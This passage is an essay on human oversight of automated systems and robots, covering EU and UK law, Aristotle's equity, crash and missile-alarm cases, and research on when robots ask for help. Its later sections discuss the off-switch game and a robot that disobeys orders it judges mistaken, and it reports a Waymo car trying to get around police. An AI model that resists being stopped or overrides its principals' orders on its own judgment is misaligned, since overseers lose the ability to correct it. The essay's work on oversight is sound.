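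Because the ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to avoid it by having a clerk click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. Huq therefore understates the protection in European law by describing it as a right to opt out, at least where none of the exceptions applies.

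The EU was revising the GDPR in late 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow. The original Article 22 therefore still applied in early December.

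The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to a machine, provided they tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also makes explicit that a decision counts as automated if no person had any "meaningful" involvement in it, so a decision that a clerk merely clicks to approve should still count as automated.

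British law relies mainly on letting people take a decision back, while EU law also restricts who may delegate it. The difference may be small for someone who wants a loan for a new kitchen, because she can wait for a review, but it is much larger for someone whose sickness benefit stops while she waits.

### What the law gives to the overseer

The EU's AI Act gives the power to overrule high-risk AI systems to the people assigned to oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation", and to stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state. The provider has to help them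 stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

This goes further than "overridable in principle", because it covers individual decisions and requires the practical means to act. But the overseer need only have these powers "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could use that phrase to argue against an override that would put people in danger, as in Moor's example of the car. The patient and the job applicant get none of these powers unless someone appoints them as overseers.

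When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may drop this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, border control, migration or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being locked up.

Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning human oversight of AI look to the GDPR for guidance. The GDPR can guide them only in part, because someone who reviews a rejected loan after a complaint can learn from the applicant what went wrong, while someone who oversees a system as it runs has to notice problems herself.

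Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The delay came partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

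Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to many robots, because the European Union removed machinery from the article's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the separate safety rules for machines, and these are due to apply by August 2, 2028.

If a model is already on the market when the rules start to apply, its maker can keep selling new units that don't meet the rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

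If a program rejects a Berlin woman's job application in December 2026, she can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, provided no person took a real part in the decision. If a recruiter did take part, the AI Act does not yet require that he understand the program's limits or be able to overrule it. A private employer may never have to meet that requirement if the program goes on sale before December 2027 and its maker never significantly changes the design.

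## Unforeseen situations and why rules fail in them

Even people who would leave routine decisions to a machine often want the power to overrule it in situations that its makers did not foresee. But they use the word "unforeseen" for at least four different things, and a human choice helps with some of them much more than with others. For the care robot, they might look like this:

- The designers never imagined the situation. Nobody thought of a nurse who gives the patient her tablet at seven.
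- The situation is missing from the training data. The designers know that old people fall, but the robot learned to recognise the patient from pictures of her standing and sitting, and it fails to recognise her on the floor.
- The designers thought of the situation and judged it too rare to bother with, such as a fire alarm that goes off just as the robot opens the drawer.
- The designers foresaw the situation but left a conflict of values unsettled. Everyone expects the patient to refuse her tablet now and then, and nobody has decided how hard the robot should press her.

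Strictly speaking, a situation is unforeseen only if the designers did not anticipate it and the robot's rules or training do not cover it correctly. The designers did not anticipate the patient's new curtains, but these do no harm if the robot still finds the drawer. The fire alarm and the refused tablet are not unforeseen, because the designers thought of both and could have dealt with them before the robot arrived. More pictures would probably solve the problem of the fall. The nurse's visit is the only case in which the designers had nothing to work on in advance.

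The number of robots also affects whether a situation is too rare to matter. If a fire alarm interrupts the evening dose once in 10,000 evenings, a single robot will face this about once in 27 years. A company with 10,000 robots should expect it about once a night.

### Correcting a general rule

Aristotle explained why even good laws go wrong in a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which appears in English as Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of equity*. His argument goes roughly like this:

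1. Every law is general.
2. On some matters, no general statement is correct in every case.
3. On these matters, a legislator can only lay down what holds in most cases, knowing that there will be exceptions.
4. When an exception comes up, someone should correct the law as the legislator would have done if he had been present.

Aristotle called this correction equity. He thought the defect came from the nature of human action, not from the law or the legislator, so more careful drafting cannot remove it. He compared equity to a measuring rule made of lead, which masons could bend to the outline of each stone.

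The family's written terms let the care robot bring the patient one tablet a day at about eight in the evening. On the night the visiting nurse had already given the patient the tablet, anyone who understood the purpose of those terms would have kept the drawer locked, and the family would have been grateful. Adding an exception for nurses would not solve the problem, because that exception would need further exceptions for cases such as the nurse giving only half a tablet or the patient spitting it out.

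Aristotle's standard also restrains whoever makes the exception, who must do what the legislator would have done rather than what she would like. It does not specify who this should be, but the job requires understanding what the rule was for. In Aristotle's day only people could do that, and his argument leaves open whether a machine could do it now.

In the mid-twentieth century, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different difficulty. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its open texture. He thought that because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, their aims are partly unsettled too. They may have wanted a quiet park without considering how much quiet they would give up for children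 in toy cars. In that case, asking what they wanted will not help, and someone has to choose between the peace of the park and the children's fun.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined residents who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, so this is an exception of Aristotle's sort, like the second tablet. The toy car is more like the "heavy" fog in Mercedes-Benz's permitted conditions, because in both cases a word is unclear.

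A robot guarding the gate of a park that bans vehicles might run on a program that sorts images into "vehicle" and "not a vehicle". If a child arrives with a toy car, the program will classify it in a fraction of a second. Nobody will have weighed the peace of the park against the children's fun, and people watching the gate won't be able to tell that this step was missed.

### Descartes and the frame problem

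Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*, quotes René Descartes's view that reason is "a universal instrument", which people can use in all kinds of situations, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for every particular action. Descartes concluded that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements to act in every human situation as reason enables us to. He also predicted that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the least intelligent person can.

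According to Morioka, computer scientists and philosophers rediscovered Descartes's point in the 1960s and 1970s as the frame problem. The frame problem is related to Descartes's point but not quite the same. It began as a puzzle about how to describe, in logic, everything an action leaves unchanged. When the care robot opens the drawer, the patient is still in her chair, the kettle is still off and the walls are still green. A program that reasons only from the statements its programmers gave it would seem to need a separate statement for each of these facts. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

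Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem. They asked how a machine could pick out the few stored facts that matter now without checking all the others. In a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to get its spare battery out of a room with a time bomb in it. The bomb goes off while the robot is still working through irrelevant effects of its plan. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon holding the battery will not change the colour of the walls.

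Descartes's machine lacks a response to the situation, whereas Dennett's robot could have the right response stored and still fail to use the relevant fact in time. A care robot that follows a schedule fits Descartes's description because it has no response to visiting nurses. A robot with a language model is closer to Dennett's if it could discuss double doses at length but overlooks the nurse's note on the table.

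Language models can give a sensible reply to nearly anything, which Descartes thought no machine could do. His argument still applies to a robot with a fixed list of responses, but no longer to machines in general.

### The argument for leaving the choice to people

Aristotle and Descartes together suggest an argument for the freedom to choose in unforeseen situations:

1. No instructions that people fix in advance give the right result in every situation.
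2. An algorithm can only carry out what its makers fixed in advance.
3. So in some unforeseen situations, an algorithm will decide badly and will not be able to correct itself.
4. A person in the same situation can recognise the exception and decide as the makers would have wanted.
5. So people should be free to choose in unforeseen situations.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of the care robot's schedule but misleading about systems that learn, which extract patterns from examples and apply them to new cases. A driving program, for instance, must handle streets it has never seen to be of any use. In *Machines do not know how to decide*, Pujol Gebellí (2021) reports that the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras thought engineers could teach cars to respect traffic rules, but that it was unclear whether the cars could respond properly to an unforeseen incident, such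 as a large puddle where a person would brake by intuition. Waymo's crash record since then is evidence that self-driving cars often can respond properly to such incidents.

But a system can also generalise wrongly from its examples. Suppose the care robot learned to recognise the patient from pictures that nearly always showed her in a red armchair. If the nurse sits there, the robot may offer the nurse the tablet. The makers did not intend this, and they may discover it only when it happens. So a learning system can handle some unforeseen situations well, but nobody can be sure beforehand which ones. This is a good reason to let someone step in, though it does not show that the person who steps in will usually be right.

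The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because people also meet the situation unprepared. When the robot calls the daughter at eight, she may know no more about the nurse's visit than it does. Sometimes a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm leaves out, which psychologists call a broken-leg case, but being human does not guarantee this. The daughter's advantage may instead be that she can ring the nurse or ask her mother. That takes a few minutes, which she has when deciding about a tablet but would not have in a car. A robot with a telephone and a language model could also ring the nurse.

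A person who makes an exception to a rule may also be acting on prejudice. Suppose a landlord's rule is to accept any tenant who earns three times the rent, but he turns down an applicant who earns enough because he "doesn't seem right". The landlord may sincerely believe he has noticed something the rule missed, when he is reacting to the applicant's accent. Rules exist partly to prevent this. Aristotle describes the equitable person as ready to take less than his due even when the law is on his side, so such a person's exceptions tend to go against his own interests. We have more reason to suspect an exception that suits the person making it.

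### Principles instead of instructions

If instructions fail because they are too specific, engineers could give robots general ethical principles instead. Michael and Susan Anderson, the designers of EthEl, proposed this in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to anticipate every decision a robot might face, but they also thought that keeping robots out of anything with an ethical side would prevent them from doing a lot of good. A robot with ethical principles could apply them to situations nobody had anticipated. For example, a robot that can decide fairly which resident of a care home gets the television remote might also be able to decide who reads a new book first.

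A learning program uses inductive logic to extract the general principle from particular cases in which people have settled what the right decision is. This happens while engineers are designing the software, so the robot does not change its principles at work. For medicine reminders, the resulting principle is that the robot should challenge a patient who declines her dose whenever accepting her decision would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

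The Andersons put this principle into Nao, a humanoid robot that can walk to a patient and bring her the medicine. First an overseer, typically a physician, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of taking the dose and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot keeps recalculating how well it is meeting its duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's choice. It reminds her when these duties, on balance, favour a reminder, and emails the overseer if the patient is about to suffer harm or lose a considerable benefit.

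This improves on a schedule, because the principle covers combinations of drug, delay and refusal that nobody listed. But it would not have helped on the night of the nurse's visit. Everything the overseer enters about harm concerns a missed dose, and there is nowhere to record that someone else has already given the dose. As the evening went on, the robot would calculate that the danger was growing and press the patient to take a second tablet. Because the principle can weigh only the information entered, the Andersons' method suits conflicts of values that designers roughly foresaw much better than facts that nobody imagined.

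The Andersons also held that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. This limit is sensible for conflicts that designers can describe to ethicists beforehand. But designers cannot consult ethicists about a situation nobody has thought of, so the robot would need some other way to tell when the limit applies.

They argued against simply leaving such decisions to humans, because humans get carried away by emotion and favour themselves and those close to them. A robot has no favourite resident to give the remote to. The argument is fair about favouritism but weaker about prejudice, because the examples come from people. If those people all undervalued the wishes of patients who speak slowly, a robot following the principle could do the same.

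### The landing at Warsaw

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. To slow down, it had wheel brakes, thrust reversers on its engines, and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes when the aircraft's logic allowed the crew to use the spoilers and reversers. The spoilers would extend only if each main landing gear bore at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required weight on both gears. Such conditions keep the devices from operating in the air, where a reverser can cause a crash.

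Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked the aircraft against a crosswind. The right gear touched the ground 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left gear did not register a touchdown until nine seconds and about 750 metres later. The tyres were sliding on water, so the wheels did not spin fast enough to meet the other condition for deploying the spoilers. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which did not work either, and asked his colleague to help. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. The other pilot and a passenger died.

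The designers had given the spoilers two ways to detect that the aircraft was on the ground, and both failed in this landing. Even in an emergency, the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. But they had been free to break off the landing and go around, which the Commission considered justified and still feasible. It attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and found that the aircraft's design had limited what they could do. It also recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

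Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated how much each factor mattered. If the spoilers and brakes had worked without delay and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. If the crew had kept within Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind, it would have stopped after about 2,225 metres. The lower speed would have put more weight on the wheels, so the braking logic would have worked as its designers intended.

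Warsaw is good evidence that a lock can take away a choice just when people need it. It is weaker evidence that people choose well in unforeseen situations, because the crew had passed up a better choice a few seconds earlier. It also does not show that the override would have been safe. A fair test would count the flights on which a crew might use it by mistake in the air.

### The missile alarm

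In the early hours of September 26, 1983, the computers at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". His instructions were to report any launch to his superiors, and under the protocol he had to base his decision on the computer readouts. Instead he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

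Petrov had some evidence that the alarm was false. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, although the protocol treated them as a support service and did not count their report as decisive. The alert was also suspiciously strong and clear. It had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure a real one could have passed them all under those circumstances. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, reports that Petrov had helped to design and install the facility, and that its builders meant to rule out false alarms. He and his colleagues took six months to find that sunlight reflecting off clouds into the satellites' sensors had caused the alert.

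Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* describes his decision as largely a guess. But the two possible mistakes had very different consequences. Wrongly reporting a malfunction would have delayed the response, but the first explosions would have revealed the mistake within minutes. If he had wrongly confirmed an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war because of a false alarm caused by clouds. Reporting a malfunction could therefore have been the right decision even if he had thought an attack somewhat more likely than not.

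Petrov had to break his instructions to make his own decision, and that decision mattered less than in the popular version of the story. Peace Magazine notes that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Several higher command centres would have assessed it, and Soviet plans at the time probably required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before any retaliatory launch.

The case shows that a person can use evidence that the official procedure sets aside and consider the consequences of a mistake, but not that putting a person in the post is enough. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. His decision was also a single guess that turned out well. To know whether officers should be free to dismiss such alarms, we would need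 to know how often they would dismiss a real one, which nobody has been able to observe.

### The pedestrian under the taxi

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with her underneath.

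The taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had designed the car to pull over after one. The car did not need to pull over because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept it from detecting this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. It dragged the pedestrian for 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

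Cruise employed people to help its cars remotely, and they connected to this one within five seconds of the impact. One of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side", according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. They could see and hear what was happening, but the car had moved before anyone could tell it to stay still.

Cruise staff later described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Cruise reported that this was the first injury to a pedestrian involving one of its cars in over five million miles. However rare the collision was, the designers needed to foresee only that the car might hit someone and lose track of where she was, which is one of the most predictable accidents a car can have. A rule that the car stays put after any such impact until a person has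 checked would have covered this case and many others that nobody has imagined.

Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind, and thinks Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early. The investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking. A stopped car blocks the road, and people in San Francisco had already complained about stranded Cruise taxis, but blocking traffic for a few minutes is acceptable when someone may be under the wheels.

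A human driver hit the woman first, without braking, and left her there, so the case doesn't show that she would have been safe among human drivers. The taxi can be faulted for acting on a mistaken classification when doing nothing would have been safer, and for acting too quickly for its human helpers to take part.

### The freeway closure

The construction closure that three Waymo cars entered near Burlingame in November 2026 is harder to call unforeseen. Road works are common on freeways, and the similar incidents in May had given Waymo's engineers half a year's notice of the problem. They may not have foreseen the exact layout of the cones that night, but they could have foreseen this kind of situation and had not solved it.

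Nobody was at the wheel to make a different decision, and remote staff can help only if they learn that something is wrong. If a car's software classifies a closed lane as open, the car will not call them. The state regulator could intervene, but it banned the cars from freeways only after these had entered the closure. The ban could still keep other cars out of the next one.

The Waymo incidents show that a system can generalise well over hundreds of millions of miles and still fail repeatedly in one familiar situation, even after its makers have tried to fix the problem. They don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also drive into road works. Finding out which of them does so more often would require counting these incidents for both, per mile of freeway.

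The Waymo car that tried to get around highway patrol cars in San Francisco raises a separate problem, because people had already recognised the exception and made the correction. The officers were holding back traffic on a road where cars may normally drive, which is almost exactly what Aristotle meant when he wrote that some matters need a special decree to fit the occasion. A human driver would have understood the order from the sight of patrol cars across the lanes. California's electronic boundaries put such orders into a form that a driverless car can follow, but an officer who has just pulled across a freeway may need cars to stop at once rather than within two minutes.

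## How a robot could recognise that it should hand over

People can choose what to do in an unforeseen situation only if they know it has arisen. A driver can see for herself that there are cones across her lane. But the care robot's patient may be dozing while her daughter is across town, and the staff who help driverless taxis remotely do not watch every car all the time. In these cases, the robot itself has to pass the decision to a person. A robot that handed over every decision would be useless, so it needs a way to identify which ones to pass on.

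### When a question costs less than a mistake

The standard rule comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an item. Applied to a robot, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The robot's best option is right with probability p. A mistake costs L, and asking a person costs c.
2. If the robot acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × L.
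3. If it asks, and the person answers correctly, the cost is c.
4. So it should ask whenever (1 − p) × L is greater than c, which means whenever p is below 1 − c/L.

If a mistake does 100 units of harm and a question does 5, the robot should ask when its confidence is below 95%. At 90% confidence, acting would do 10 units of harm on average, twice as much as asking. At 98%, acting would do only 2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the robot only has to know which side of the threshold its confidence is on, not the exact figure.

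The care robot can make two mistakes, and they may not be equally bad. Suppose we rate bringing a second dose as 100 units of harm, withholding a dose that is due as 20, and calling the daughter as 5. The robot should bring the tablet if it is more than 95% sure that a dose is due, keep the drawer locked if it is less than 25% sure, and otherwise call her.

The rule can also be used to judge whether a door sensor should make the robot call whenever someone has visited. If a nurse has already given the dose on 2 of every 100 afternoons with visitors, bringing the tablet after a visit carries a 2% risk of a double dose. If the burden of a call is scored as 5, calling is worthwhile only if the harm of a double dose is scored above 250 on the same scale.

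People also give wrong answers. If the daughter is wrong 10% of the time and her mistakes cost 100 too, asking her costs 15 on average, and the robot should ask only when its confidence is below 85%.

All of this depends on the robot's confidence being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A robot that is 99% confident but right only 90% of the time will never ask, even though its actual error rate is always above its own threshold for asking.

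The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a machine to abstain. One is ambiguity, when more than one answer fits the case. The other is novelty, when the machine had little or no training data on similar cases (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but a poor sign of novelty, because a machine can be very confident about something unlike anything it has seen. To detect novelty, the robot has to compare the new case with earlier ones.

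### Asking at a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets a robot ask for help without relying on its confidence being accurate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The robot then decides whether to ask as follows:

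1. Beforehand, people collect calibration cases, which are examples of the situations the robot will meet, and mark the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. They record how much confidence the model gave to the right option in each case.
3. They set a cut-off that the right option reaches in a chosen share of these cases, such as 85%.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one is left, it acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

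With a cut-off of 0.3, a robot that gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one has to ask, because both scores are above the cut-off. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, it heats the plastic bowl. The method works because a new case of the same kind is no more likely to be unusually hard than the calibration cases were, so the right option should reach the cut-off about 85% of the time.

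Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. They set a target of completing 75% of tasks, and the arm completed 74%. It asked for help at 58% of steps, while a simpler method needed help at 72% of steps to complete 72% of tasks. Without help, the arm completed 38%. The system still chose correctly at the target rate with a worse language model, which was biased towards the last options on the list, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

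This is an achievement, but the arm needed help at least once in 92% of trials, which would soon tire a human helper. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduced the number of requests for help by training the language model to leave fewer options above the cut-off.

Ren and colleagues also assumed that the robot could carry out whatever step the person chose. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy dropped that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026). Their system predicts where ten candidate movements would lead, describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. If one outcome fits, the robot acts. If several might fit, it asks what the person meant, and if none fits, it asks her to guide the arm. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in whenever she chose, and 16% when the robot asked for help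 whenever several versions of its control program disagreed.

When a robot asks for help matters a good deal. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a simulated arm to estimate how far its next movement would differ from an expert's. In one comparison, the arm succeeded in 62.8% of tasks without help and 72.0% when it asked for help at the 49% of decision points where it was least certain. Asking equally often but at random gave a success rate of only 65.5%. The method met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of control model and task set. But the targets ranged from 35% to 80%, so a robot could meet one and still fail most of the time. The expert was also another program, not a person.

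A robot that makes many decisions in a row needs a guarantee for the whole sequence. If it is right 90% of the time at each of six independent steps, it gets all six right only 53% of the time. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, therefore calibrated on the hardest step of each complete route. They tested one program that followed spoken-style directions through scans of real buildings. Without help, it reached its destination on 71.2% of routes. This rose to 91.1% when it asked for help at about a third of its decision points, and to 98.8% when it asked at 68.7% of them. The helper was a simulator that knew the whole map and never made a mistake, so help from a person could at best match these figures.

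An error rate also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. A care robot would meet a 90% target if, out of 100 evenings, it gave the right dose on all 90 quiet ones and the wrong dose on all 10 with visitors.

### Cases unlike the earlier ones

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix of situations as the calibration cases. An unforeseen situation is often missing from that mix.

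If the new cases differ only slightly from the old ones, the guarantee weakens only slightly. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the guaranteed rate falls by no more than the distance between the two mixes of cases, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. If the target is 90% and the distance is 0.3, the right option still reaches the cut-off at least 60% of the time. If the distance is 1, there is no guarantee. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) confirms that no method can guarantee coverage for arbitrary new cases, and adds that this distance is impractical to estimate directly.

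Feliren and colleagues saw the effect when they calibrated their method on familiar buildings and tested it on new ones. The method's options included the correct turn at the target share of steps, but in all but one of the reported conditions, it fell short of the target for complete routes.

A robot can watch for signs that its surroundings have changed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a running test that compares each new case with the ones already collected and builds up evidence that they differ. Such a test might detect that the patient has moved in with her daughter. It would be unlikely to detect a single unusual evening, because unusual cases also occur occasionally when nothing has changed.

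The nurse's visit is a harder case still, because it changes what the robot should do without changing anything the robot can detect. Neither low confidence nor a test for novelty would therefore make the robot call anyone. A robot that can talk could get the information it needs by asking the patient every evening whether she has already had her tablet, provided she can remember. If the harm of asking is rated 0.1 on a scale where a mistake is rated 100, then under Chow's rule the robot should ask whenever it is less than 99.9% sure.

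### The off-switch game

These methods determine when a robot should ask, but they assume it will accept the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that tries to do what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to her, U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

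Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. If the person is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0, written E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is greater than both if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

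Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1:

- Acting yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting for a perfectly rational person yields 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she prevents the harm.
- Waiting for a person who decides wrongly at rate e yields 9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9 − 11e.

Waiting beats acting only if 9 − 11e is greater than 7, so e has to be below about 18%. Experiments are needed to show whether people do that well when a machine hands them a decision. The type of mistake matters too, because the robot gets 7 if the person approves everything, the same as if it hadn't asked, but 0 if the person refuses everything.

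The limit becomes much stricter as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not.

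Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They recommend that designers represent the uncertainty accurately, which is difficult when an action is harmful for a reason nobody has thought of.

In the original game, the person knows what the action is worth to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), she and the machine may each see only part of the situation. A machine that sees everything she sees has no incentive to defer to her, and giving her more information does not always make the machine more willing to defer. So the care robot has a reason to wait for the daughter's answer only if she can find out something it does not know.

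### Learning when help is useful

A robot can learn from experience when a person's help tends to work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. They could guide it by placing points on a map, but they also had to check pictures of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with an alert whenever the robot had made no progress for a fixed time, and one with alerts timed by a learned rule. Under the learned rule, the robot tended to call for help when it was unlikely to get further alone and a person was likely to improve matters.

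| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot therefore interrupted people less and got more done. Most participants were novices, and the test covered only one kind of task, but it used a real robot and busy people, unlike the simulations with a perfect helper.

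However, the learned rule treats progress as success, which suits exploration better than medicine. Even a robot that explores the wrong tunnel counts as succeeding if it moves quickly. The rule would not have led the care robot to hand over on the night of the nurse's visit, because the drawer opened without trouble and the robot was not stuck.

### A robot that leaves something out

Sometimes a person objects without being asked, and the robot has to decide whether to obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders as evidence of what the person wants and does what it estimates would suit her best. The second robot can do better if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. For instance, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow,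 but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

This result requires the robot to have the right model of what people care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the person. The robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features was much safer. The robot was more obedient at first and still ended up doing better than one that obeyed blindly.

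Suppose the care robot's model, like that of the Andersons' robot Nao, can't represent doses given by other people. If the patient tells the robot at eight to take the tablet away, the model includes no circumstance in which that order would be right. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake, even though it is the best evidence the robot could have that its model is incomplete.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and works out what it would have done by itself. If its model is complete, a robot of the type they study should nearly always agree with a person's first order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

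A trial can reveal only what comes up while it runs, and a visit from a nurse who comes twice a year probably won't. So the care robot also needs a simple rule that does not depend on its model. If the patient says she has had her tablet, or tells the robot to take it away, the robot should lock the drawer and call someone. Milli and colleagues would let robots judge orders more freely in the long run, but want them to err on the side of obedience for now. This seems right when obeying is safe, as it is for a tablet that can wait until the daughter answers, but it would be wrong for the toddler in the car.

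### What the robot does while it waits

A person takes time to answer, so the robot has to do something in the meantime. It can stop, carry on, or carry on more cautiously, such as by driving slowly towards the kerb.

Stopping is the obvious choice for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, where a red button cuts the power. But a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright, and cutting it makes the robot collapse, perhaps onto someone, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (September 2026). Engineers therefore have the robot first stand still with its arms at its sides, but even that may be unsafe if the floor is slippery, people are close by, or the robot is carrying something.

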